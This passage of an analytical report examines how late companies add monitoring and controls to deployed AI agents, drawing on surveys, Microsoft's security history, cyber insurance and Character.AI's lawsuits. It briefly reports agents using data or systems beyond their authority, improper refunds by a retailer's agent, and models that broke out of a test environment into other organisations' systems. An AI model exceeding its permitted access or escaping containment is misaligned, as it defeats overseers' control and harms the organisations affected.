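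Sponsors may also gain by making their product look standard. LangChain calls observability "table stakes", which suggests to a customer without it that everyone else already has it. Elastic writes in a blog post that 94% of companies are setting up observability for language models or plan to, but its own survey found 85%. The 94% includes the 9% of companies that said they had no plans to do so.

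In Monte Carlo's survey, among engineers and architects who said their organisation had deployed agents too fast, 63% had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about, and 70% expected to rebuild much of what they had released. Sekuj gives the same two percentages for those at organisations where the engineering team alone is accountable for failures. Where engineers and leaders share accountability, the figures are 39% and 22%. That difference would be useful evidence on the effect of clear ownership, but these results need particular caution because identical figures for two different groups may mean that somebody mixed them up. Even if the numbers are right, organisations that share accountability may be more careful in general.

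Respondents can bias results in the other direction, because people in charge tend to think well of their own controls. Monte Carlo found that 58% of leaders, but only 46% of engineers and architects, said their organisation had documented criteria for when an agent is ready for release. Among the most senior technical leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. Cequence reports that 94% of the leaders in the EMA study were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited each agent to the access its task required. Rubrik warns that the 23% in its report is probably too high.

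The choice of respondents also affects how often customers seem to find the faults. In EMA's study, seven of 202 organisations said they most often first heard of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. In Monte Carlo's, 52% of engineers and architects said they were likely to learn of a problem through a customer complaint. Some of the difference arises because EMA asked about agents exceeding their authority, while Monte Carlo asked about any failure. Engineers probably also hear about complaints that never reach a security chief.

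These biases have opposite effects, and nobody can calculate which is larger. But the academic researchers, who had no monitoring product to sell, also found a large gap in 2022, so the sponsors probably didn't invent it.

### Large firms and small ones

According to the timing rule, an established company has little reason to wait to add monitoring, because its products usually survive. The surveys show that many wait anyway. Everyone in the Monte Carlo and EMA surveys worked at an organisation with at least 1,000 employees, and most reported weak controls or a rushed release. The argument that young products can do without monitoring doesn't explain why these companies wait.

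Comparisons between firms of different sizes are rare. LangChain found agents in production at 67% of organisations with 10,000 or more employees and at 50% of those with fewer than 100, but it doesn't publish its observability figures by size. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90% of respondents at companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at companies with revenue above $5 billion. The largest companies may have better controls, or their managers may see less of what goes wrong.

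Large firms already have monitoring tools, but covering one more system can still be expensive. In Dimensional Research's survey, 18% of managers at companies with more than 20,000 employees said that unexpected observability costs were frequent, compared with 4% at companies with 500 to 1,000. Across all the organisations surveyed, 42% deployed observability only in critical environments to save money. A new AI feature may not count as critical until it has caused trouble. Pogorelec reports that in Splunk's survey, observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored at 57% of organisations, and half had received a surprise bill that year. These costs strengthen the case for monitoring the most dangerous actions first.

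Differences between industries are even harder to judge. Healthcare, where a wrong answer can injure someone, made up about 6% of the sample in both surveys (roughly 80 people in LangChain's and 30 in Dimensional Research's), and neither report gives separate monitoring figures for it. Technology companies made up 63% of LangChain's sample, so its results are weak evidence of how hospitals, banks or shops monitor their agents.

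### Which controls come first

LangChain's survey gives the clearest evidence on the order in which firms add controls, because the same people answered questions about several controls. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some observability and 45% scored live outputs. So at least 49% had observability without live scoring, and at most 6% had the reverse. Unless many firms added live scoring and later dropped it, firms almost always add observability first.

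Many teams have logs even before release. About 57% of all respondents had agents in production and 89% had observability, which implies that about four in five of those without agents in production had it too. The same arithmetic suggests that about a quarter of those without agents in production were evaluating live outputs. Since they should have had no live outputs to evaluate, they may have been counting small pilots or interpreting the term loosely.

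No survey reports alerts separately in the same way, and the figures on stopping an agent come from different samples. The table lists the available figures in order.

| Control | Share that has it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 94% | LangChain's respondents with agents in production |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 72% | The same group |
| Ability to disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes | about 64% | Monte Carlo's engineers and architects who thought deployment was too fast, in Sekuj |
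| Scoring of live outputs | 45% | LangChain's respondents with agents in production |
| Check of an agent's authority at the moment it acts | 34% | EMA's technology and security leaders, in Mascellino |
| Automated detection and containment within minutes | 32% | The same group |
| Automatic stopping of an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% | Salt Security's respondents |

Manual off switches seem to be much more common than automatic ones. Many firms may even add the manual switch before live scoring, although the figures for the two come from different surveys. The retailer instead added its alert a week before its off switch. A switch without an alert helps little, because nobody presses it until a customer complains or an accountant notices a loss. In EMA's study, 54.5% of leaders said containing an out-of-scope action took hours and manual work.

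Only about a third of the organisations in EMA's study checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted, the kind of control that would have stopped the retailer's improper refunds. The others relied on permissions granted earlier or on periodic reviews. The share may be low because companies start with whatever their existing software provides, which usually includes logs, rather than choosing controls for their value.

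Splunk's results may help explain why the later steps are slower. According to Pogorelec, about half of respondents said their observability tools weren't built to monitor AI, and 38% said their organisation hadn't settled who was responsible for monitoring it. More than half had no way to measure the quality of the agents their own IT teams used. Software can collect logs without anyone being responsible for them, but somebody has to decide which outputs are bad and what to do about them.

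### What the surveys imply about adoption lag

None of these surveys records both when a system went live and when somebody began monitoring it, and a snapshot of current controls can't supply those dates. Suppose 100 agents are live and 45 of them have live scoring. This could happen if every deployer adds scoring exactly a year after launch and 55 of the agents launched within the past year. It could also happen if 45 agents had scoring from the first day and the deployers of the other 55 never added it. The average lag is a year in the first case and can't be calculated in the second.

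LangChain's repeated surveys offer a rough way to choose between these possibilities. The share of respondents with agents in production rose from 51% to 57% in a year. If the two samples were alike and nobody had withdrawn an agent, about 11% of the organisations with agents in production would have launched their first one during that year. Of the respondents with agents in production, 55% did not score live outputs. Even if this group included all the newcomers, about four-fifths of it would have had an agent in production for more than a year.

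The calculation is unreliable because the people who answer a public questionnaire change from year to year, and an organisation may have replaced its first agent with a new one. Some teams without live scoring may also have alerts on particular tool calls, which would count as monitoring. Such comparisons can be unstable in other surveys too. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to, fell from 75% to 56% in one month.

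Monte Carlo's survey comes closest to measuring timing. Almost two-thirds of respondents, and 75% of software developers and engineers, thought their organisation had deployed agents faster than its teams felt fully prepared to support. More than half of the engineers and architects did not report having agreed, documented criteria for release. These answers depend on memory and on what people mean by "fully prepared". Still, they suggest that controls were often missing at launch for reasons other than a need for live data, because release criteria can be written without it.

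The evidence suggests that the lag varies greatly by control. It is usually close to zero for basic logs. Live scoring probably takes more than a year at many organisations, and some may never add it. Most organisations still lack automatic stopping. The retailer had a working alert after 126 days, so it may have been quicker than many.

A better survey could ask deployers when one of their AI systems got its first real user, and when an alert about its behaviour first reached someone who could act on it. Many would struggle to give even the first date, since 47% of leaders in EMA's study had no reliable inventory of their agents. Companies can't monitor systems they don't know they have, and the share that didn't know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year, according to Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026).

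## Whether building security in earlier has worked in ordinary software

AI agents are too new for a multi-year comparison of deployers that monitored them early and deployers that started late. In ordinary software, companies have tried for more than twenty years to move security work from the weeks after an attack to the months before a release. Microsoft's attempt is one of the best documented.

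### The worms of 2001 and Gates's memo

In June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its web-server software, but few customers installed it. Less than a month later, Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), used the flaw to infect nearly half a million servers, as Lemos recounts in *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security*. Another worm, Nimda, soon followed and was harder to remove. eWeek (2002) reported an estimate that Code Red caused $2.6 billion in damage. The owners of the infected servers presumably bore most of that cost, while Microsoft faced long support calls, angry customers and a hostile press.

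Microsoft had set up a team to reduce such flaws in early 2000. The team trained developers and helped them review their code, but for its first two years it didn't have enough authority to get every development group to focus on security. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, said in a 2002 interview on DevX that this "simply wouldn't have happened" without a company-wide initiative.

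That authority came from Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, who emailed all employees on 15 January 2002. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* reprints the memo, in which he told staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. He argued mainly on commercial grounds that Microsoft was about to stake its future on a new set of internet products, which customers would not use unless they trusted the company. The timing fits Anderson's argument that a software seller does best to add security after it has won its market.

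### The security push

In the last week of January, four Microsoft employees trained about 8,500 colleagues in writing secure code. From 1 February, everyone who worked on Windows stopped other work. They began with threat models, which set out what an attacker might want from the product and how they could get it. Then they reviewed code, attacked the product themselves and looked for features they could switch off. A named developer had to sign off on every file. By the end of March they had made several design changes. Other teams, including those for Office and SQL Server, later stopped their usual work for a month or two to do the same. According to Lemos, Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million.

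Windows Server 2003 was the first operating system to benefit from Microsoft's security push, but it was already nearly complete and in testing. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, call this timing a historical accident. Microsoft compressed work that should have started at the design stage into two months.

Meanwhile the older products were still in use. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached 90% of vulnerable SQL servers within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. In August the Blaster worm infected millions of PCs, and Microsoft sent programmers to answer calls from customers. Lemos quotes an employee who thought Blaster finally spurred the whole company to act.

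### The Security Development Lifecycle

In 2004 Microsoft's senior managers approved a permanent version of the process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and made it mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. This covered about 90% of the company's products, according to *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005).

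Under the SDL, a product team begins by asking the central security team for an adviser. During design, it builds a threat model for each component, estimates the risks and chooses a defence against each serious one. It also limits what an attacker can reach by switching off features that few people need and giving the rest as few permissions as possible.

While the team writes the code, scanning tools search it for known dangerous patterns. The team also fuzzes the program, feeding it large amounts of malformed input to see whether it breaks. Developers still review code by hand, because the tools miss some flaws. Once the product is working, the team stops for another security push, partly to check code carried over from earlier versions.

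Two to six months before a product was finished, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review. The product could not ship without one. The team used the review to tell senior managers how well the software was likely to withstand attack, not just whether it had passed. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to return to the earlier stage where those flaws should have been caught. After release, staff investigated each reported flaw and used what they learned to improve the tools and training.

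Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. The team considered penetration testing, in which people try to break into a finished product, a much less useful way to find flaws. These were opinions, and Microsoft had never dropped any part of the process to see what difference it made.

The first products to go through the whole process came out in November 2005, nearly four years after Gates's memo.

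### What Microsoft's counts show

Microsoft's best-known result is that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 had in its first year. Microsoft (2005) published this in an interview with Michael Howard, a senior security manager. Computerworld reported a similar comparison of Windows Vista with Windows XP, and Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* describes security researcher Dan Kaminsky's fuzzing tests of Office.

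| Comparison | Older product | Newer product | Fall | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year, Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | – | – | 63% | Microsoft |
| Security bulletins, same two products | 62 | 24 | 61% | Microsoft, in Naraine |
| Vulnerabilities in the first year, Windows XP and Windows Vista | 129 | 66 | 49% | Microsoft, in Computerworld |
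| Flaws found by fuzzing, Office 2003 and Office 2010 | 126 | 7 | 94% | Kaminsky, as reported by Microsoft |

Counts of disclosed flaws are weak evidence, because they depend on how hard people look and on who does the counting. Microsoft had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so it rated the security bulletins for that system years later, knowing which product each one concerned. One bulletin can also cover several flaws. Vista spread slowly among companies, which may have given attackers less reason to study it. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, told Computerworld that Vista was a major improvement, but that what attackers were targeting and how painful the patches were to install mattered more. Microsoft had yet to patch 45% of Vista's known flaws by the end of its first year, against 42% of XP's.

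Some of the bias probably runs the other way. Researchers may well have searched Windows Server 2003 harder, because its first year included the Blaster worm, while Windows 2000's first year ended before Code Red. The Office tests avoid much of this problem because one outsider tested several versions. But they cover only flaws that fuzzing finds, and Microsoft had been fuzzing its own products for years by 2010.

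Even if flaws really did fall, starting security work earlier may not have been the cause. Between these releases Microsoft also moved to monthly updates, improved the software that delivers them, and used a compiler setting that blocks many attacks on memory errors. Vista's web browser ran in a restricted mode that limited what an attacker could do. Most of the security work on Windows Server 2003 came late in its development, so the 63% figure is better evidence for working on security before release than for starting at the design stage. Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to claim conclusively that the SDL worked.

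An independent review, Poll's *Two decades of secure software development*, is less encouraging. Poll notes that memory errors made up about 70% of Microsoft's security flaws in 2006 and still did in 2018, despite heavy investment in training and scanning tools. The total number of flaws may still have fallen, but the constant share suggests that these measures worked no better against memory errors than against other flaws. Poll sees more promise in "shifting down", which means changing the underlying technology so that a mistake becomes impossible. For example, the buffer overflow, a memory error, disappeared from a well-known list of the top ten risks to web applications because most of those applications use programming languages that prevent it.

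Microsoft's priorities also changed over time. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into the Microsoft email accounts of more than 500 people, including senior American officials, according to GeekWire. A US government review board called the intrusion preventable. The board concluded that the company had moved away from the principles of Gates's memo, according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*.

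### What other companies adopt first

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) shows how security practices spread beyond Microsoft. Its assessors interview about 20 people at a company and record which of 121 security activities the company carries out. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analysed 322 of these assessments, made at 211 companies between 2008 and 2020. It focused on 43 activities that belong to development teams and sorted them into prevention, detection and response.

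From 2015 on, the same 12 activities each appeared in more than half of assessments. Six of these detect flaws, four respond to flaws in released products, and only two prevent flaws. Hiring outside penetration testers, for instance, appeared in 86% of assessments. Microsoft's central team had a low opinion of penetration testing, but a company can buy it without changing how its developers work.

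A single assessment can't show when a company adopted an activity, and the surveys on AI monitoring have the same weakness. Weir and colleagues therefore compared successive assessments of the 70 companies that had more than one. Companies tended to adopt the 12 common activities first. They tended to adopt prevention later than detection, but the average difference was only nine percentage points and varied widely between companies.

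Weir and colleagues suggest that prevention comes later because it is hard to justify to managers. Teams can show managers the flaws they find but not the ones they prevent. A company has the figures to argue for prevention only after it has done some detection and response. Responsible-AI staff face the same problem when managers ask for proof of harm before paying to look for it.

"Detection" in this study mostly means testing and reviewing software before release, so the result doesn't show that companies start by monitoring live products. Only 5% of assessments found developers monitoring how an application behaved in use. Operations staff may have done more of this, but the study left out their work. Even so, the figure is very low for companies that already had a dedicated software security group.

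Companies adopted security activities in no consistent pattern until 2015. Over the next five years, the number of prevention activities roughly doubled and the number of detection activities grew by about 30%. The less common activities tended to appear together with others belonging to the same job, such as software architect or release manager, so they seem to spread through particular roles as much as through orders from a central team. Mandatory code review was among both the five activities that companies most often adopted between assessments and the five they most often dropped.

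All these companies cared enough about security to take part in a long assessment. Two of the four researchers worked at Synopsys, which ran BSIMM commercially. The data record what companies do but don't measure whether it works. Weir and colleagues infer that the 12 most common activities are probably the most cost-effective, but they may be common because they are the easiest to buy or to explain to a finance director.

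### Whether earlier work reduces harm

Some evidence links security work to results. Weir and colleagues cite two studies of healthcare organisations by Kwon and Johnson, one of which covered 2,386 organisations. Those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures afterwards, and longer gaps between breaches, than those that invested in response to one. But organisations that invest early may also be more careful in other ways. Weir and colleagues also cite a mathematical model by Barth and others in which a defender who waits for attacks can do about as well as one who prepares, provided the one who waits learns from the whole history of attacks and doesn't overreact to the latest. A deployer without monitoring would struggle to do this because it may not know that an attack has happened.

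The largest recent study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), examined almost 147,000 packages in npm, a public library of free JavaScript code. An automatic tool scored each project from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review and regular maintenance. The researchers then matched high-scoring projects with low-scoring ones that were similar in age, size, popularity and other respects.

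High-scoring projects had fewer open vulnerabilities. But the tool's overall score normally includes a mark for having no open vulnerabilities, which may account for some of this association. High-scoring projects also took about 75 days longer on average to replace components with known flaws, though larger and newer projects tended to be faster. Code review, considered separately, was associated with more open vulnerabilities. Reviewers may find flaws that would otherwise go unreported, or riskier projects may do more reviewing, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

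Larger reported gains come from the literature on DevSecOps, the practice of building automatic security checks into the system that tests and releases each code change. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) repeats claims that a technology firm cut security incidents by 30% and that a financial firm cut the vulnerabilities it found after release by 40%. Both claims come from case studies by a single outside organisation, and the paper warns that the results may not be typical. *Automating the RMF* (2025) reports that one early design decision removed much of the later work of meeting US government security rules, but gives no figure.

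Adoption has been uneven. The security company Pynt surveyed 250 security professionals in 2025. ITPro's *Shifting left might improve software security, but developers are becoming overwhelmed* reports that 47% of their organisations had moved security work earlier in development, and another 27% were doing so. The most common main challenge, named by more than a third, was false positives, which are warnings about flaws that don't exist. Pynt's chief executive said few companies were seeing the gains they expected. Pynt sells security products, so it benefits if companies think their existing tools produce too many false positives. The survey also did not measure whether software became more secure.

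*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) points to a different obstacle, citing a review by Rajapakse and others of 51 studies of DevSecOps adoption. The review found that researchers often propose technical solutions to organisational and behavioural problems. In research on AI monitoring, simpler dashboards are likewise a common answer to the question of who is responsible.

This evidence moderately supports doing security work before release. It provides much less information about how early in development the work should begin, or how much harm it prevents.

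### What carries over to an AI agent

Most parts of Microsoft's process have a counterpart for the retailer's refund agent, but each leaves something for monitoring to catch.

| Part of the SDL | Counterpart for the refund agent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model at design | A list of what each tool can do, and who loses if the agent misuses it | Harm that nobody imagined |
| Code scanning | A scan of the refund tool's code and permissions | Decisions that the language model makes |
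| Fuzzing | Simulated customers, including some with ineligible orders | Requests unlike the simulated ones |
| Final Security Review | A release gate run by someone outside the product team | Changes to the model, policy or customers after launch |
| Investigation of reported flaws | A new test or alert after each incident | Faults that nobody reports |

Threat modelling would probably have helped the retailer most. If the retailer had asked in January what could happen when an eligibility check was skipped, it would have found the gap in the refund tool. Making the tool reject unchecked orders would be a small example of shifting down.

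The comparison is weaker where an agent's behaviour depends on things that change. A flaw in ordinary code is usually there at release, and a good enough reviewer could find it. Attackers may find new ways to exploit it, but the code stays the same until somebody edits it. An agent's correct answers can become wrong overnight, as the retailer's did when the return window changed. A release gate therefore has to run again after every change to the policy or the model, and some failures will still appear only in use.

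Deployers can get a fix to their users more easily than Microsoft could in 2003. By one researcher's estimate, fewer than one in ten SQL Server users had installed the patch when Slammer struck, so even a prompt fix protected few people. The retailer runs its own agent and can correct it for every customer in an afternoon. Finding a fault quickly after release therefore helps the retailer more than it helped Microsoft, as long as the agent's mistakes are reversible. If an agent can delete a database or send money that nobody can recover, the protection has to be in place before the agent acts.

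Poll argues that developers should build the means to monitor and respond into software from the start, even though they will use them only after release. In BSIMM's terms, the retailer would be adding a form of detection that was observed in only 5% of assessments of security-minded companies.

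## What customers, insurers and incidents have changed

Computer worms and the fear of losing customers pushed Microsoft to start security work earlier. Companies that deploy AI now face similar pressure from customers and publicised failures, and some face it from insurers. Any of these pressures could lead a company to build controls before release, or only to add them once the product is in use.

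### What a supplier must show before a sale

Before buying an AI product, a large company usually sends the supplier a security questionnaire on topics such as where the supplier stores data, who can access it and how the supplier handles incidents. The supplier attaches any independent reports it has to its answers. A poor answer can lose the sale, so the sales team now wants controls that the engineers had postponed. In the startup example, waiting to build monitoring saved the firm $23,000 on average. One contract that depended on monitoring and brought in more profit than that would reverse the decision to wait.

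Two kinds of independent assessment are common. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, and outside auditors certify companies that meet it.

| Document | What it tells the buyer | When a new product can first have it |
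|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | What the supplier says about its own controls | Before release |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The controls had a suitable design on one date | Around release |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Months after the controls start |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company has a working system for managing AI | After the company has run the system and audited itself |

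These documents lead companies to add controls earlier, in time for their first sale to a cautious buyer, but that sale may come long after the product goes live. A startup can sell to small firms that don't ask about controls, then build its monitoring when a bank becomes interested.

A good SOC 2 report can also miss the fault that matters. Every report covers security, but covering whether a system processes things correctly is optional. If the retailer had bought its refund agent from a vendor with a spotless report, the improper refunds would still have gone ahead, because the gap was in the retailer's own refund tool. Shoppers bear the loss when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but they don't send questionnaires.

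### A company that followed ISO/IEC 42001

*TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes what TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a logistics firm in the UK, did under the standard. Three of the six researchers worked for the company. Its Sidekick assistant answers employees' questions from internal documents and computer code.

TVS already had formal systems for managing information security, quality, and health and safety. When it compared them with ISO/IEC 42001, it found gaps, and most of the work needed was on AI risks, monitoring, and continuous improvement.

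TVS then built monitoring that counts messages and users, times the responses, and breaks usage down by department, job title and individual. In data from March to June 2025, the average response time rose to 46 seconds on some days. None of this data would reveal a wrong answer. TVS treats the counts as a starting point for later safety measures, such as a channel for employees to report incidents.

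The company learned more about quality from interviews than from usage counts. Of the 24 members of the IT department interviewed, 13 said Sidekick's answers lacked technical detail. An auditor could reasonably accept both the counts and the interviews as measurement, since the standard lets each company choose what it measures. But counting usage is not the same as monitoring for unwanted behaviour. The difference may not matter much for an internal assistant that shows its sources and cannot pay anyone. However, a company that took the same approach to a refund agent would be certified without having an alert for ineligible refunds.

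It is also unclear how much customers influenced the decision. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute it to the value of standards and the approach of the EU's AI Act, and don't mention any customer asking for certification.

### Partners, investors and recruits

Business partners can also set conditions. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed 225 AI startups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* and found that 58% had written principles for ethical AI. Startups that shared data with a large technology firm were about 23 percentage points more likely to have them, after adjustment for size and location.

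These startups were also more likely to have turned down business (by 23 points), dropped training data (by 15 points) or dismissed an employee (by 10 points) because of their principles. That makes it less likely that the principles were only for show.

The result doesn't prove that partners caused the change, and Bessen and colleagues don't claim that it does. Technology firms may prefer to work with startups that already have principles. Only 6% of the startups contacted replied. The survey asked about principles, training data and hiring rather than how firms monitor live products, so it shows at most that a powerful partner can influence a small firm before any law does.

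The evidence on investors is confusing. The paper's abstract lists later-stage funding among the factors that make principles more likely, but in the main analysis startups with such funding were 25 points less likely to have them. The claim seems to rest on a more complicated model with two measures of funding. Even in that model, startups that met both measures were about 16 points less likely to have principles than startups that met neither. The abstract of the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), no longer mentions funding.

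*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), a larger survey, gives a more plausible picture. Of its 376 startups, 59% had ethics principles. Later funding was related to whether a startup had dropped data, turned down business or hired programmers from minorities, but not to whether it had a policy. Investors may care more about what a firm does than about its written policies, or well-funded startups may find it easier to turn work away.

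Companies also compete for staff. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and argue that firms adopt them to attract AI scientists, who tend to favour such practices. Again, this is a better explanation for statements of principle than for alerts.

### What cyber insurance achieved

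An insurer that pays for a company's failures has good reason to demand controls before cover starts. Cyber insurers have had more than twenty years to do this, with mixed results. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve security. Insurers were competing for business and lacked data on which controls prevented losses.

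Insurers became stricter when ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020. Many began refusing to cover companies without multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This led companies to add the control before they had suffered an attack, an effect few other private pressures have had.

It is less certain how much multi-factor login helped. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used multi-factor login for all their sensitive data, remote access and administrator accounts were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. The difference was much larger for companies that used hardening, which means switching off unneeded features and tightening settings. Insurers may have favoured multi-factor login partly because it is easy to ask about.

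Insurers also have to trust what applicants say about their security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor login. Travelers had required the login but checked it only after a ransomware attack, when it found that the login protected the company's firewall but not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

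### AI exclusions and AI policies

Older business policies often don't mention AI, so insurers and customers can't be sure whether they cover a chatbot's mistakes. Some insurers have responded by excluding such claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for almost any use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professionals.

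Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. Armilla must assess the system before offering cover, and someone must measure its performance later to support a claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents. Such policies could bring evaluation forward to the start of cover, but it is too early to know whether they do.

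Policies that exclude AI and policies that cover it with conditions should both encourage monitoring, since a deployer without cover pays for its own failures and a deployer with cover has to meet the insurer's conditions. Deployers have the least incentive to monitor when an old policy covers AI by accident and the insurer asks nothing about it.

In the startup example, an insurance discount can't cover the cost of the full system. The firm's own expected loss is $10,000, so a fair premium would be about $10,000. Even if the insurer waived the whole premium for a firm with monitoring, waiting would still be $23,000 cheaper.

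A premium discount could pay for building the alert on the most dangerous action before release. Building it early costs the firm $2,750 more than waiting and saves the insurer $5,000 in expected claims, so any discount between those two sums would leave both better off. The rest of the monitoring would be built early only if the insurer refused cover without it and the firm needed that cover, perhaps because its customers require insurance.

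### Character.AI and the order of events

Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with invented characters. The company's history shows how controls can follow lawsuits.

| Date | Event | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | The service opens to the public | 0 |
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old user in Colorado dies by suicide | 14 |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old user in Florida dies by suicide | 17 |
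| 22 October 2024 | The Florida boy's mother sues. The company announces safety changes and says it recently added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline | 25 |
| 12 December 2024 | Days after two Texas families sue, the company describes a separate model for users under 18, with stricter filters | 27 |
| March 2025 | The company offers parents a weekly summary of their child's use | 30 |
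| September 2025 | More families sue, including the Colorado girl's parents | 36 |
| 29 October 2025 | The company says it will end open-ended chat for users under 18 | 37 |
| 25 November 2025 | Its deadline for doing so | 38 |

Character.AI introduced a model made for teenagers about 27 months after launch, 13 months after the first of the two deaths and 51 days after the first lawsuit. The company had filtered some content before then, so the 27-month lag applies to controls for teenagers and not to all monitoring. About 11 months later, it concluded that minors should not have open-ended chats at all.

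The suits probably hastened the changes, but the dates can't show by how much. In October 2024 the company said it had been working on safety for six months, and by the autumn of 2025 regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on it. Whether the families are right about what caused the deaths is a separate question.

The company could have built most of this without live data. It knew from the start that teenagers used the service, and it could have foreseen that some users would talk about suicide. A pop-up that responds to certain phrases is simple to build. As with the retailer's eligibility alert, most of the delay was avoidable.

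A lawsuit against one company may not lead others to act before they are sued themselves. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, almost a year after the Florida suit against Character.AI but only five weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI. At both companies, new controls for minors came years after launch and soon after the company's own first suit of this kind. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, however, and OpenAI already had other protections.

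### Failures that don't lead to controls

Most failures never reach a court. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by BSI, a British standards body that also sells certification. Three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents, so at least a third of the businesses with a failure had no such process. Some may have had their failure too recently to set one up, but the figures are not evidence that one failure is enough to make a business do so.

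The technology news site VentureBeat has run surveys on whether companies let AI agents change live systems after automated tests alone, without a person's approval. The results are more detailed and rather contradictory. The June results come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), some of the July results from Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), and the rest from Plumb.

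| | June 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow some changes without human review, or are preparing to | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | – | 20% | 42% |
| Had a customer-facing failure in something that had passed internal tests | 50% | 49% | 61% |

The rows may not all cover the same groups of companies. The July and August figures on human review cover only companies that deploy autonomous agents, while June's may cover everyone. Of all August respondents, 47% allowed unreviewed changes or were preparing for them. August's failure rate covers only companies that test before release, so the rise from 49% to 61% may not be real.

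### Did companies become more cautious in August?

The fall from 75% to 56% may partly reflect who answered, because the two samples were made up of different people, VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points, and a fall this large would be hard to attribute to chance.

People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the sample in July and 53% in August. This change can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than average to drop human review in both months, so a larger share of them should have pushed the overall figure up. Among these buyers alone, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

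In the same surveys, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Large companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the August sample probably differed from July's in ways that nobody recorded. That difference may explain some of the fall in the headline figure. July's figure may also have been unusually high, in which case June is the better starting point and the fall is smaller.

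Between the two surveys, from 21 July to early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had got into other organisations' systems, as TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts. In OpenAI's case, the models broke out of a closed test environment. These incidents happened at developers, mostly during testing, and were not failures of ordinary business products, but they could still have made managers less willing to let an agent act alone.

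In the July results, according to Renascence, companies that had already suffered a customer-facing failure were moving faster to remove human review. This is evidence against the simple view that companies learn from their mistakes. These companies may have drawn the wrong lesson. More likely, companies that use agents heavily have both more failures and more reason to automate approval, because people can't keep up with the volume.

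Companies were also cautious before the summer. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a survey of 500 companies by Infosys and HfS Research from earlier in the year. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Limits on tasks and data access take effect before an agent does any harm.

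If the August change was real, it was useful, because human approval stops a bad update before customers see it. It had not yet affected budgets much. In August, 30% of respondents said human review would be the kind of reliability spending that grew most, compared with 31% in July, and 26% chose observability, compared with 30% in July.

### Tracing that comes switched on

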